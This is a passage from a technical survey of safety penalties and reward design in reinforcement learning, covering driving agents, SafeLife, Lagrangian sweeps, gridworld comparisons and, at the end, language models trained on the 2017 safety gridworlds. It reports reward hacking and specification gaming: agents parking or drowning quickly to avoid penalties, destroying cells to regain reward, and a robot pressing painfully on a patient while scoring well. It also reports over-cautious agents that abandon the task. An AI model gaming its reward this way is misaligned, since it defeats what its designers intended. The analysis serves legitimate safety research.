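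Results from driving agents partly support the objection. *DriveMind* (2025) describes agents trained with PPO whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, and they learned to drive at close to zero speed. But without a reward for progress, standing still is the best policy however large the penalty is, so the problem in that case is the objective. A case closer to the objection, from the same paper, is an agent trained with SAC on a reward for smooth driving, which was often too cautious because large safety penalties outweighed everything else.

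*CaRL* concedes the objection. Its reward function gives 100 points for completing a route and subtracts 1 for a collision, which also ends the episode. The paper explains that the penalty must be small enough that, early in training, the agent does not score worse by driving than by staying parked. A crash halfway through the route returns 49 and parking returns 0, so the reward function fails the preference test.

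### From the objective to the trained car

Yet the agent that *CaRL* trained crashes much less than its predecessors. On a benchmark of long town routes, it hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as an earlier reinforcement learning planner called Roach, and it hardly ever hit pedestrians. This shows that a car can learn to avoid most crashes under a reward function that scores a crash higher than parking. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the *CaRL* agent trained on 30 times as much experience as Roach.

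This is possible because the best policy is usually neither to crash nor to park. A completed trip has a higher return than either in all nine reward functions. The preference test and the indifference point measure when driving becomes worse than refusing to drive, but recklessness depends on how careful driving compares with dangerous driving.

In the roundabout task, the reward for speed adds up to the same total whether the car takes 25 seconds or 35, so the slower trip loses only 10 points, at 0.1 per step. A crash halfway loses about 620. Slowing down therefore increases the expected return if it reduces the chance of a crash by more than 1.6 percentage points. A car that maximised this return would put substantial weight on avoiding crashes, but it would still accept a 1 percent chance of a crash on a 125-metre drive to save ten seconds, which no sensible driver would do.

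A reward function can also pass the preference test and still favour the hazardous route. In the two-route example, if harm ends the episode, a trip with harm returns less than refusing the trip at any penalty P, so the reward function passes. But the robot still takes the short route unless P exceeds 7.5.

Examining the objectives is also not enough to determine how much of a trained car's crashing is due to poor learning. That requires the returns of trained policies, which only three of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping reported. The rest used other measures, such as success rates, which can't distinguish a faulty objective from faulty learning.

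### Practice since the audit

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found much the same practices, a year before they proposed the risk penalty described in the previous section. A dozen of the works they reviewed used the simplest safety term, a fixed, hand-set penalty that is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Most of the works simply added the reward terms together, and many of the others weighted them by hand. The reviewers warn that if an obstacle blocks the road, a car may earn more reward by hitting it than by waiting, because the penalties for lack of progress eventually exceed the penalty for the collision.

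Their review is weak evidence about change, since it includes five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues had studied closely. It does show that no standard method of checking reward functions had emerged. The only validation framework Abouelazm and colleagues found was the 2021 checks, which they considered impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

Newer reward functions still give similar results. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these final rewards count and parking scores 0, driving has a higher expected reward than parking until five in seven trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or five in eight in a collision with a pedestrian. The penalty is 5 points larger for hitting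 a person, which distinguishes between kinds of harm as the 2024 review recommends, but the scale is still far from realistic.

*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) penalizes a collision by 500 points and rewards reaching the goal with 200. On those two numbers alone, driving scores better on average than staying parked if fewer than two trips in seven end in a crash. But the car also loses at least 5 points for every step it stands still, so a hundred such steps lose it at least as many points as a collision.

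*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) removes one cause of the problem. It scores driving in 3.2-second segments, and a collision replaces the segment's entire return with −5, so progress made earlier in the segment no longer counts. A parked car scores higher than −5. The penalty is still small compared with the return of about 27 that a perfect segment could earn if the car made full progress at every step. The system also applies penalties outside the reward function, and the calculations above ignore any such safeguards.

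Low penalties can also be deliberate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw each agent's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the agent as an input. They do this to simulate traffic with many kinds of driver, including careless ones with weights near 0.

Shaping also remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for heading, smooth steering and the gap to the car in front, along with a small bonus for each step without a collision. The car would presumably receive this bonus even while parked.

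*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the preference test into a tool by proposing a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. The paper cautions that the metric can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe.

Others have automated the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function based on the results. The paper covers simulated robots, not cars. Of 67 policies trained for humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well on the benchmark's reward,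 but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

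## Experiments that vary the penalty and hold the rest fixed

Knox and colleagues compared returns by calculation, without training agents. To find out how a penalty affects trained behaviour, researchers run a sweep, in which they train many agents that differ only in the penalty weight. They then plot each agent's task return, excluding penalties, against the harm it causes. Training is partly random, so each weight needs several runs with different random seeds.

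An algorithm that always found the best policy for the two-route robot would produce a plot with only three points, for the short route, the detour and refusing, no matter how many penalty weights the researcher tried.

A perfect learner also never causes more harm when the penalty rises. Suppose policy A, with return J_A and harm C_A, is best at weight P, and policy B is best at a larger weight P′. Then

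J_A − P·C_A ≥ J_B − P·C_B and J_B − P′·C_B ≥ J_A − P′·C_A.

Adding the two inequalities gives (P′ − P)(C_A − C_B) ≥ 0, so B causes no more harm than A. By the second inequality, B must cause strictly less harm if it earns less than A. If a sweep finds that a larger penalty lowers the return without lowering the harm, either the algorithm did not find the best policy or harm is measured differently in the penalty and in the plot.

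### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a grid environment based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead and updates at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating live cells on marked squares or removing unwanted red ones, and one more point for reaching the exit. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, but the agent neither earns nor loses points for disturbing them. The side-effect score compares the green patterns after an episode with what they would have become if the agent had done nothing.

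The training penalty was cruder. It subtracted λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, except the goal cells and the agent's own, and added λ back if the agent restored the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley kept the side-effect score out of training to test whether an agent could avoid damage that nobody had listed for it. They trained the agents with PPO and phased the penalty in gradually.

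On boards where nothing moved by itself, raising the penalty reduced both task completion and side effects fairly gradually. In pattern creation, agents with no penalty completed 48 percent of the task, with a side-effect score of 0.35. At λ = 1 these figures were 42 percent and 0.21, and at λ = 1.5 they were 26 percent and 0.13. The results for pattern removal looked very different on boards with "spawners", which keep producing random yellow cells.

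| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

An agent that leaves the yellow patterns alone scores about 0.1 on them, because they are random. At λ = 0.5 the agent still removed most of the red cells, but it also destroyed nearly all the yellow ones and used almost the whole episode. Each new yellow cell was a change from the starting state, so the agent regained lost reward by destroying it. Adjusting the weight λ can't fix this, because the penalty counts the wrong thing as harm.

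Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes further sweeps on the boards with spawners. In pattern removal, changing the weight made little difference to performance or safety as long as it stayed small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to nearly zero, because the agents had stopped attempting the task. Safety improved only after performance had collapsed, and for a range of weights both were worse than with a small penalty. A perfect learner couldn't produce this result if the penalty and the side-effect score measured the same harm.

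For pattern creation, the agents' combined score was

75 × (share of task completed) + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × (side effects).

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero, and every agent in the sweep scored below zero. Completing half the task in the full 1,000 steps earns 37.5 points, which a side-effect score of 0.19 cancels. Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalized agent completed about half the task with a side-effect score of 0.27, so it would score about −15. This result depends on multiplying the side-effect score by 200. With a factor of 100, the same agent would score about +12. Someone has to choose this factor, just as they have to choose λ.

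In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach the exit. It can walk through green patterns, which collapse or spread when disturbed, or through random yellow ones, which soon recover. In the 2019 experiments, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64 to 6.7 percent, while the side-effect score rose from 0.62 to 0.65. At a penalty of 0.2, the agent completed 3.4 percent of levels and the score was 0.75. Episodes also became about twice as long, which gave the agent more time to do damage. In the later sweep, larger penalties did reduce side effects, but the remaining effects were substantial, and no penalty size produced an agent that reliably chose the yellow region. Changing the discount factor made little difference.

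At least in the 2019 version, the objective and the learning were probably both at fault. The green patterns in this task oscillate and the yellow ones change at random, so a penalty for any departure from the starting state applies even if the agent never touches them. The damage is also hard to trace to an action. Cells next to the agent can't change, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out. The 2019 agent also had no memory and often walked in circles in front of obstacles, even without a penalty.

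### Eight trade-off curves

The most thorough sweep so far is in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026). It covers eight simulated-robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tests. In four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit.

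For each task, the study trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and ten seeds per multiplier. This took 2,000 runs of 35 million steps each. Another 480 runs compared fixed multipliers with automatic ones. The study measured return and cost over the last 5 percent of training.

The slope of the resulting curve is the extra return that an agent gains for each extra unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues single out three shapes:

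- In Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. Tightening the limit from 100 to 50 would lose little return, while tightening it from 20 to 10 would lose a lot.
- In Button, the curve is close to a straight line, so each unit of cost is worth about the same everywhere.
- In Hopper, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

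The Hopper curve can't be the best possible, because it dips below a straight line between two of its points where it flattens and then steepens. A designer could reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the policies at its two ends. Either PPO missed better policies in the middle range, or averaging and smoothing distorted the curve. The algorithm also matters, since SAC gave a curve of a different shape and a worse trade-off than PPO in a smaller test on Circle with 15 multipliers and five seeds.

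The researchers then used the sweep to pick the best fixed multiplier for two cost limits per task, and trained new agents with it. They compared these agents with ones trained under the plain multiplier rule and under Stooke and colleagues' PID controller. In each of the 16 comparisons, the winner was the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit. The plain rule won seven, the controller six and the fixed multiplier two. In the remaining comparison, Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit.

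Neither automatic method was best in every test, and their ranking could change within a task. In Push, the plain rule did better at a limit of 10 and the controller at 25. But the controller ran with only one setting, with the derivative term switched off, so it may do better with tuning.

The fixed multiplier did surprisingly poorly, given that it was chosen from 250 runs per task. Its average cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons, the same number as the controller's, while the plain rule's did so in four. In other cases the fixed multiplier was far too cautious. In Circle, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of only 4.75. Return and cost varied so much between seeds that values read from the curve predicted the next ten runs poorly. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, because a method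 that meets the limit on average can still produce individual policies that break it.

### What a multiplier of 1 means

A value of λ means little unless one knows the units of reward and cost. If the two-route robot's rewards and step penalty were both multiplied by 100, so that it lost 50 points per step instead of 0.5, the task would be the same but the threshold would rise from 16.7 to 1,667.

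Spoor and colleagues therefore rescale the updates, following Stooke and colleagues. At each update, the algorithm calculates two gradients, which are the changes to the policy that raise return fastest and raise cost fastest. It multiplies the cost gradient by a factor β that makes the two equally long, and then moves the policy by

(return gradient)/(1 + λ) − λβ × (cost gradient)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, return and cost have equal influence. Return has ten times the influence of cost at λ = 0.1 and a tenth of it at λ = 10. The sweep therefore covers the same range of relative influence in every task, whether returns are around 5, as in Button, or in the thousands, as in Walker2d.

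In the original units, however, the penalty per unit of cost is λβ, and β changes with the policy. A fixed λ in this study is therefore not a fixed penalty like the one in the threshold formula, and a designer can't copy it into a reward function. Even after rescaling, the λ that met a given limit varied widely between tasks.

### Abrupt and smooth trade-offs

Whether the trade-off is abrupt or smooth depends partly on the task. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1 and earns 10v. If its risk of harm is 0.2v² and the penalty for harm is P, its expected return is 10v − 0.2Pv², which is highest at v = 25/P. The robot drives at full speed when P is 25, at half speed when P is 50 and at a quarter speed when P is 100, so it slows gradually as the penalty rises. If the risk is 0.2v instead, the expected return is (10 − 0.2P)v, and the robot drives at full speed for any P below 50 and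 stands still for any P above 50.

The return–cost curve bends in the first case and is straight in the second. With a fixed penalty P, the best policy is at the point where the curve's slope equals P. On a bending curve, that point moves gradually as P grows. A straight stretch has the same slope throughout, so the best policy jumps from one end to the other when P passes that value. The two-route robot's best policy jumps because the robot has only a few policies to choose from.

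Randomness in the policy can smooth a jump. With an entropy bonus like SAC's, a robot that makes a single choice between the two routes should pick each with a probability proportional to exp(expected return/temperature). At a temperature of 1, it takes the short route across the hazard 77 percent of the time when P is 10, half the time at 16.7 and 8 percent of the time at 30. At a temperature of 0.1, it switches almost completely as P passes 16.7. Without the bonus, it would never take the short route at P = 30.

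Averaging over seeds can also make an abrupt trade-off look smooth. In Spoor and colleagues' HalfCheetah task, runs with the fixed multiplier for a limit of 400 had an average cost of 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Three runs with a cost of 950 and seven with no cost would give almost the same figures. If the runs did split that way, the average suggests a moderate level of caution that no single run showed.

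Learning can cause an additional jump in behavior because refusal reinforces itself, as it did for the untrained two-route robot. This may be why performance in SafeLife's pattern removal collapsed so suddenly. A somewhat larger penalty would have had little effect on an agent that could remove red cells without touching the green ones, but none of the agents became that skilled.

### Fixed weights against learned ones

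Sun, Khairy and colleagues (*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, 2024) compared five fixed penalty weights with a learned multiplier on a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant. The agent, trained with PPO, sets the plant's power output to follow changing demand while keeping one temperature above a minimum and another below a maximum. The score in the table is the reward for following demand, minus 1 for each violation, regardless of the weight used in training.

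| Penalty weight | Time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |

Violations nearly disappear as the penalty weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and further increases have little effect. The policy doesn't collapse at higher weights, at least up to 0.5. The agent must set an output at every step, so it can't avoid the task, and it needs to depart from demand only when a temperature nears its limit.

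The agent with the learned multiplier spent only 0.18 percentage points less time in violation than the agent with a weight of 0.4, though Sun and colleagues call the learned multiplier distinctly superior. The agent with a weight of 0.5 spent 0.16 points more time in violation than the one with 0.4. A perfect learner would not do worse under a larger penalty, so differences of this size may be training noise. The learned version also had a separate multiplier for each temperature limit. Its clearest advantage is that it found suitable values, close to 0.4 and 0.5, in a single run.

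Its multipliers start at zero and can only rise. Sun and colleagues chose this to keep the policy from swinging between safe and unsafe behaviour, as it can under the plain rule. But a multiplier that rises too far early in training, while the agent is still clumsy, can't come down again.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces abrupt behaviour to the multiplier's objective. For a policy with average cost c and a cost limit d, the multiplier λ should minimise λ(d − c). If c is below d, the minimum is at λ = 0. If c is even slightly above d, the expression keeps falling as λ grows, so λ should be as large as the algorithm allows. The plain rule avoids this jump only by taking small steps. Adding a term such as ½ελ² makes the response gradual, because the minimum is then at λ = (c − d)/ε when c is above d and at zero otherwise.

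Designers who use a learned multiplier λ must still set some numbers, such as its maximum value. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied this cap for agents that learn from recorded data. In a simulated drone task, the average cost was more than 13 times the limit with a cap of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10. In tasks where the cost was already low, a high cap could reduce the reward. A cap that is too low has the same effect as a fixed penalty that is too small. For example, the two-route robot would never leave the short route with a cap of 16.

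*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that a poorly chosen learning rate for λ often made training unstable or worsened the balance of reward and safety. *OSIL* (2026), which learns from recorded examples of unwanted behaviour, compared fixed and adaptive penalties with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. Both were sensitive to the coefficient, but the adaptive penalty consistently reached a lower cost.

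### Changing the penalty after training

In all these sweeps, changing the penalty also changes the course of training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the penalty to already trained policies. The agent is a neural network that stays fixed after training and adapts to a new task by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action. At each step, the method multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), so a larger λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely.

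They tried eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. Larger values lowered the return in all five, and also lowered the share of episodes that went over the cost limit in a gridworld and two running tasks. In the two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, that share rose and fell irregularly as λ increased.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, raising λ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next step. But the prediction covers only that step. An action that avoids a cost now can lead to a path with more hazards, and in these two tasks the robot can't detect a hazard until it touches one. Here too, the penalty is based on immediate predicted cost, while the plot shows violations over a whole episode.

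The largest λ that kept the return above 75 percent of its unpenalized level was 1 in the gridworld, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The researchers had divided the costs by their standard deviation in each environment, so differences in cost units do not fully explain the thirtyfold range.

They also compared a fixed λ, chosen on training tasks, with one that the method adjusts after every episode. On new tasks, the adaptive λ had a lower average cost in four of the five environments and a higher one in Ant. Much of the difference may come from the size of the penalty. On the training tasks, the adaptive λ had typically risen above the fixed one in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and stayed below it in Ant. In the gridworld, the two λ values were similar, and so were the average costs, at 3.45 for the adaptive λ and 3.47 for the fixed one.

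### When a more capable agent does worse

A sweep shows how one kind of agent responds to different penalties. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead kept a flawed reward function fixed and varied the agent's capability. In four simulated environments, they changed the size of the agent's network, how fine-grained its actions were, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. They scored each agent on the flawed reward it trained on and on a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted.

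Four of their nine flawed rewards had the right goals but the wrong weights, as a reward does when its penalty is too small. One of the four penalized lane changes too little in simulated traffic, and with it the true reward dropped suddenly once networks passed a certain size. The other three showed no such drop as networks grew, but longer training on a misweighted reward for an Atari game did lower the true reward.

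The two-route robot can behave in the same way at P = 10, where the reward function favours the short route. Suppose the short route requires more precise steering than a small network can manage. The small network takes the detour, with a risk of 0.02. A larger network learns the short route, earns more training reward and causes ten times as much harm. If both networks could steer well enough, the extra size would make no difference.

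A designer who finds a penalty that seems safe with a small network may therefore need to repeat the sweep with a larger network. At P = 30, the detour scores higher under the objective, so a more capable learner should be more likely to find the careful policy.

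## Gridworld comparisons of actor-critic agents with other learners

The algorithm also affects whether training finds the careful policy. Several researchers have compared algorithms under the same rewards in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. The best route on such a map is usually easy to work out, so researchers can more easily tell whether a failure comes from the objective or from the learning.

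### The cliff walk

The best-known comparison comes from the section *Q-learning* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. An agent must walk from one end of a cliff to the other. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top of the grid takes 17. The agent picks a random move on a tenth of its steps to keep trying alternatives. This is called ε-greedy exploration, where ε is the share of random steps.

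The textbook compares two learners, Q-learning and SARSA. Neither has an actor. Like DQN, both usually take the action with the highest Q-value. Suppose the agent takes an action in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The two methods then move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′).
- SARSA uses r + γ × (the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next in s′).

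Q-learning estimates the return of an agent that always makes the best move. Such an agent never falls, so the best route is along the edge, and Q-learning learns to take it. But during training the agent still moves at random on a tenth of its steps, and a quarter of those moves go over the cliff. It therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of falling from each square along the edge, and it falls on roughly one trip in four.

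SARSA's estimates include these slips. Each square beside the cliff carries an expected penalty of 2.5 points, and the edge route has ten more such squares than the upper route, which adds 25 points. The upper route takes only four extra moves, so SARSA learns to take it and earns more than Q-learning during training. By the threshold formula, a penalty of 16 would have been enough to make the upper route better for an agent that explores this much.

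Both Q-learning and SARSA learn the penalty for stepping off the cliff, but Q-learning values the squares along the edge as if the agent will never step off. SARSA avoids the edge only because the agent sometimes explores at random. If the agent explored on only 1 percent of its steps, it would lose an expected 2.5 points to falls by walking along the edge, less than it would lose by making the four extra moves of the safer route. Sutton and Barto note that if exploration is gradually reduced to zero, both methods learn to walk along the edge.

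SARSA looks safer than Q-learning only if falls are counted during training, when it falls less often. In a test with exploration switched off, neither learner falls, and Q-learning scores −13 against SARSA's −17.

DQN uses Q-learning's target. The critics of A2C and PPO estimate the return of the current policy, including its randomness, as SARSA does. The cliff walk therefore suggests that A2C and PPO should stay further from hazards than DQN while they are still exploring.

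### Water, whisky and lava

Leike and colleagues tested a similar pair of algorithms in 2017, A2C and Rainbow (a version of DQN with several later improvements). They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds, then removed the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Its policy sometimes lost its randomness early and stopped exploring. In the three tasks that involve a danger to the agent, it loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

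In the water task, Island Navigation, the episode ends if the agent enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. The agents also received a reading of their distance from the water, which was meant to help them avoid it during training, but neither algorithm could treat the reading as a constraint.

The paper describes the reward and the hidden performance score as identical in this task, but in the code that Leike and colleagues released, entering the water subtracts 50 from the hidden score and nothing from the reward. If the 2017 agents trained with the same rewards, their only loss from drowning was the chance to reach the goal, and the 100 accidents were partly due to the objective.

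The whisky task has the same structure as the cliff walk. A flask on the way to the goal gives 5 points, but an agent that drinks it then moves at random on 90 percent of its steps and takes far longer to arrive. Leike and colleagues left A2C out because it doesn't use ε-greedy exploration, and compared standard Rainbow with a version that used SARSA's target. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued drinking as if it would walk straight to the goal afterwards. The SARSA version learned to walk around the flask.

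Rainbow normally adds up several steps of real rewards before it estimates the rest. The researchers cut this to one step for the comparison because, with three, the standard version also soon learned to avoid the whisky. Real rewards after drinking reflect how badly the agent then moves, so even a slight shift towards on-policy learning was enough to teach it not to drink.

In the lava task, stepping into lava loses the agent 50 points and ends the episode. The agents trained on one map and were tested on two others, where the edge of the lava had moved by one row. Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the new maps and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents walked straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

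These two failures are very different, but both produce low scores. An agent that follows the best training route into the new lava dies on its third move and scores −53, while one that pushes against a wall for 100 steps never touches the lava and scores −100. A2C's slightly lower average could therefore mean that it got stuck more often and died less.

A larger penalty for lava would not have helped much either. On the training map, the shortest safe route passes beside the lava and returns 42, while a route through the middle of the map returns 40. Only the middle route is safe on all three maps, but for an agent that no longer explores, the shorter route returns more whatever the penalty. Hao's robot arm had the same problem with pillars that grew after training.

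The 2017 results from the three tasks provide no evidence that actor-critic agents are more reckless than other learners. Only the whisky task provides a controlled comparison of on-policy and off-policy learning, and the on-policy learner was more careful in that task.

### Predators on a small map

A larger and more recent comparison suggests the opposite. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested DQN, PPO and A2C in gridworlds built on the 2017 code. Each map has 5 × 5 squares inside a wall. In one task, the agent only has to find food and stay on it. Danger Tiles adds squares that injure the agent. In Predators, the danger comes from animals that move at random.

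Pihlakas ran each algorithm with three neural networks. Two were convolutional networks with two or three layers, which process the map as an image, and the third had no convolutions. Each combination was run for 100 trials. In each trial, an agent trained from scratch for about a million steps and was then tested on 100 episodes of 400 steps each. In one version of the experiment, the layout changed with every episode and the test used new layouts. In the other, the layout stayed the same throughout. The table gives the range of average scores across the three networks, and the scores for random movement and a set of handwritten rules.

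| Layout | Agent | Food only | Danger Tiles | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | DQN | 19.9 | 19.5 to 19.8 | 19.0 to 19.2 |
| Changing | PPO | 4.5 to 9.5 | −1.0 to 10.1 | −46.4 to −22.1 |
| Changing | A2C | 0.5 to 0.6 | −1.2 to −0.8 | −49.2 to −13.9 |
| Fixed | DQN | 19.8 | 19.5 to 19.9 | 18.1 to 19.1 |
| Fixed | PPO | 15.8 to 17.8 | 6.1 to 16.9 | −21.3 to 7.8 |
| Fixed | A2C | 8.1 to 16.0 | 1.0 to 12.6 | −40.2 to 5.5 |
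| Either | Random movement | 0.9 | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| Either | Handwritten rules | 19.9 | 19.9 | 18.2 |

The scores appear to be averages per step. In the food-only task, the random agent scores about 4 percent of what the handwritten rules score, which is also about how often an agent wandering over 25 squares stands on any one of them.

DQN came close to the best possible score in all three tasks and beat the handwritten rules at dodging predators, so a million steps were enough to find a good policy on these maps. PPO and A2C did much worse, and with changing layouts every version of them scored far below random movement in Predators. However, the other columns of the table make it doubtful that actor-critic algorithms ignore danger.

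### Failing to learn or ignoring danger

An agent can come to harm because it never learned to do anything useful, or because it learned the task but ignores the hazard. The food-only task helps to distinguish these cases because it contains no hazard. With changing layouts, A2C scored below random movement on this task, so it had not learned to find food, and it had presumably not learned to recognise a dangerous square either. Its results in Danger Tiles, which are about the same as random movement, are therefore not evidence of whether it ignores danger.

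The rules of Predators suggest why A2C did so much worse than random movement there, which failure to learn alone doesn't explain. A predator that steps onto the agent stays there until the agent moves away. According to the guide to the code, biological-alignment-benchmarks' *Biologically and economically aligned multi-objective multi-agent gridworld-based AI safety benchmarks*, agents can choose to stand still, and an injury is counted whenever an action ends on a predator's square. A random agent soon moves away, but one that stands still or keeps pushing against a wall is injured on every step once a predator reaches it.

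A policy that has settled on a single action would fit all of A2C's scores with changing layouts. In the food-only task and Danger Tiles, it would end up on an arbitrary square, which would be food or a danger tile about as often as by chance, so its average score would be close to that of random movement. Staying put would be disastrous only in Predators. Leike and colleagues had seen A2C policies lose their randomness in this way. This explanation is a guess, since the published averages combine food and injury, but someone could check it in the project's logs, which record each step and keep the two scores separate.

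The evidence that agents really disregard danger is stronger with fixed layouts. PPO with the plain network scored 17.0 in the food-only task and 16.9 in Danger Tiles, so it had learned to find food and to avoid dangerous squares that don't move, but it scored −21.3 in Predators. On a fixed map, an agent can do well by memorising one route to the food and staying there, without looking at its surroundings. Such a policy avoids fixed dangers but can't react to moving ones.

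The language model GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. Pihlakas gave it text descriptions of the map and one practice episode, without changing its weights. It scored 19.95 in the food-only task, 19.85 in Danger Tiles and −67.25 in Predators, the worst result of any agent. Each score comes from a single test episode, but the pattern is hard to explain by general incompetence.

If the penalty for injury had been too small, or missing from the training reward, the objective would be at fault. Pihlakas defines reward and score with a single function, which suggests that the agents trained on the quantity the table reports. The framework also allows a designer to score agents on something hidden from them, and the paper doesn't explicitly rule this out for the experiments, but DQN's results make it unlikely. An agent that lost nothing when a predator caught it would have had no reason to leave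 the food, and DQN could hardly have reached 19 without dodging. If all three algorithms had the same reward, the problem with PPO and A2C is how they learned.

The actor-critic design may not be the cause, though. Pihlakas used the implementations in Stable Baselines3, a software library, and doesn't describe any tuning. By default, the library gives PPO and A2C no bonus for randomness, while DQN starts with entirely random moves and keeps at least 5 percent of them random throughout training. With those defaults, DQN would be far less likely than PPO or A2C to get stuck on one action. Leike and colleagues found A2C especially sensitive to the randomness bonus and adjusted it from task to task.

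The training budget also favours DQN, because A2C can't reuse old experience. On a fixed map, where there is less to learn, A2C with the plain network improved from 0.6 to 16.0 in the food-only task. More training might well have narrowed the gap on changing maps too.

So the results in the table don't contradict those from the cliff walk. SARSA's caution depends on accurate estimates of the reward its own policy will get, and an agent that can't yet find food probably can't make them. Poor estimates of danger may also have caused PPO's failure with predators, but it isn't possible to tell from scores alone what a critic has learned.

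DQN isn't reliably careful either. In some experiments, Pihlakas saw it do very well in 95 percent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 percent. Such failures barely change the average, which would still be 18.9 if 95 trials scored 19.9 and five scored zero. A study with ten seeds would have a 60 percent chance of missing a failure this rare, and removing the worst quarter of runs, as was done in 2017, would probably remove all the failed ones.

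With changing layouts, DQN also did no better than random movement in a task where the agent loses points for eating too little or too much. It scored about −91, while the handwritten rules scored 8.2. DQN's success with predators therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of penalty.

### Language models on the 2017 maps

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, describes language models trained to play four of the 2017 gridworlds. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each step, the model received the map as text, reasoned about it in writing and chose a move. The prompt explained neither the goal nor the rewards.

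The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. It runs a group of episodes (four in this study) from the same starting point and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Critic errors therefore can't explain any disregard of danger in these models.

The lava task was the clearest success, as models of all sizes learned to reach the goal. In the water task, however, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one of three runs, scoring about 45, close to the maximum.

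The researchers give two reasons for the failure. The models confuse water with the goal because both end the episode. Ending the episode early also brings a smaller penalty than wandering, as it did for the robot that had strayed 100 steps from its goal. A model that drowns on its second move scores −2, while one that wanders for the full 50 steps scores −50. When none of the four episodes in a group succeeds, GRPO reinforces the quick drownings.

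This works only if the reward contains no penalty for water, as in the released code. The models' scores before training suggest that the study used those rewards. In the lava task, the smallest and largest models both averaged −52, the score for walking into lava on the second move and losing 50 points. In the water task, the largest model averaged −2.1, about the score for walking into water on the second move with no further penalty.

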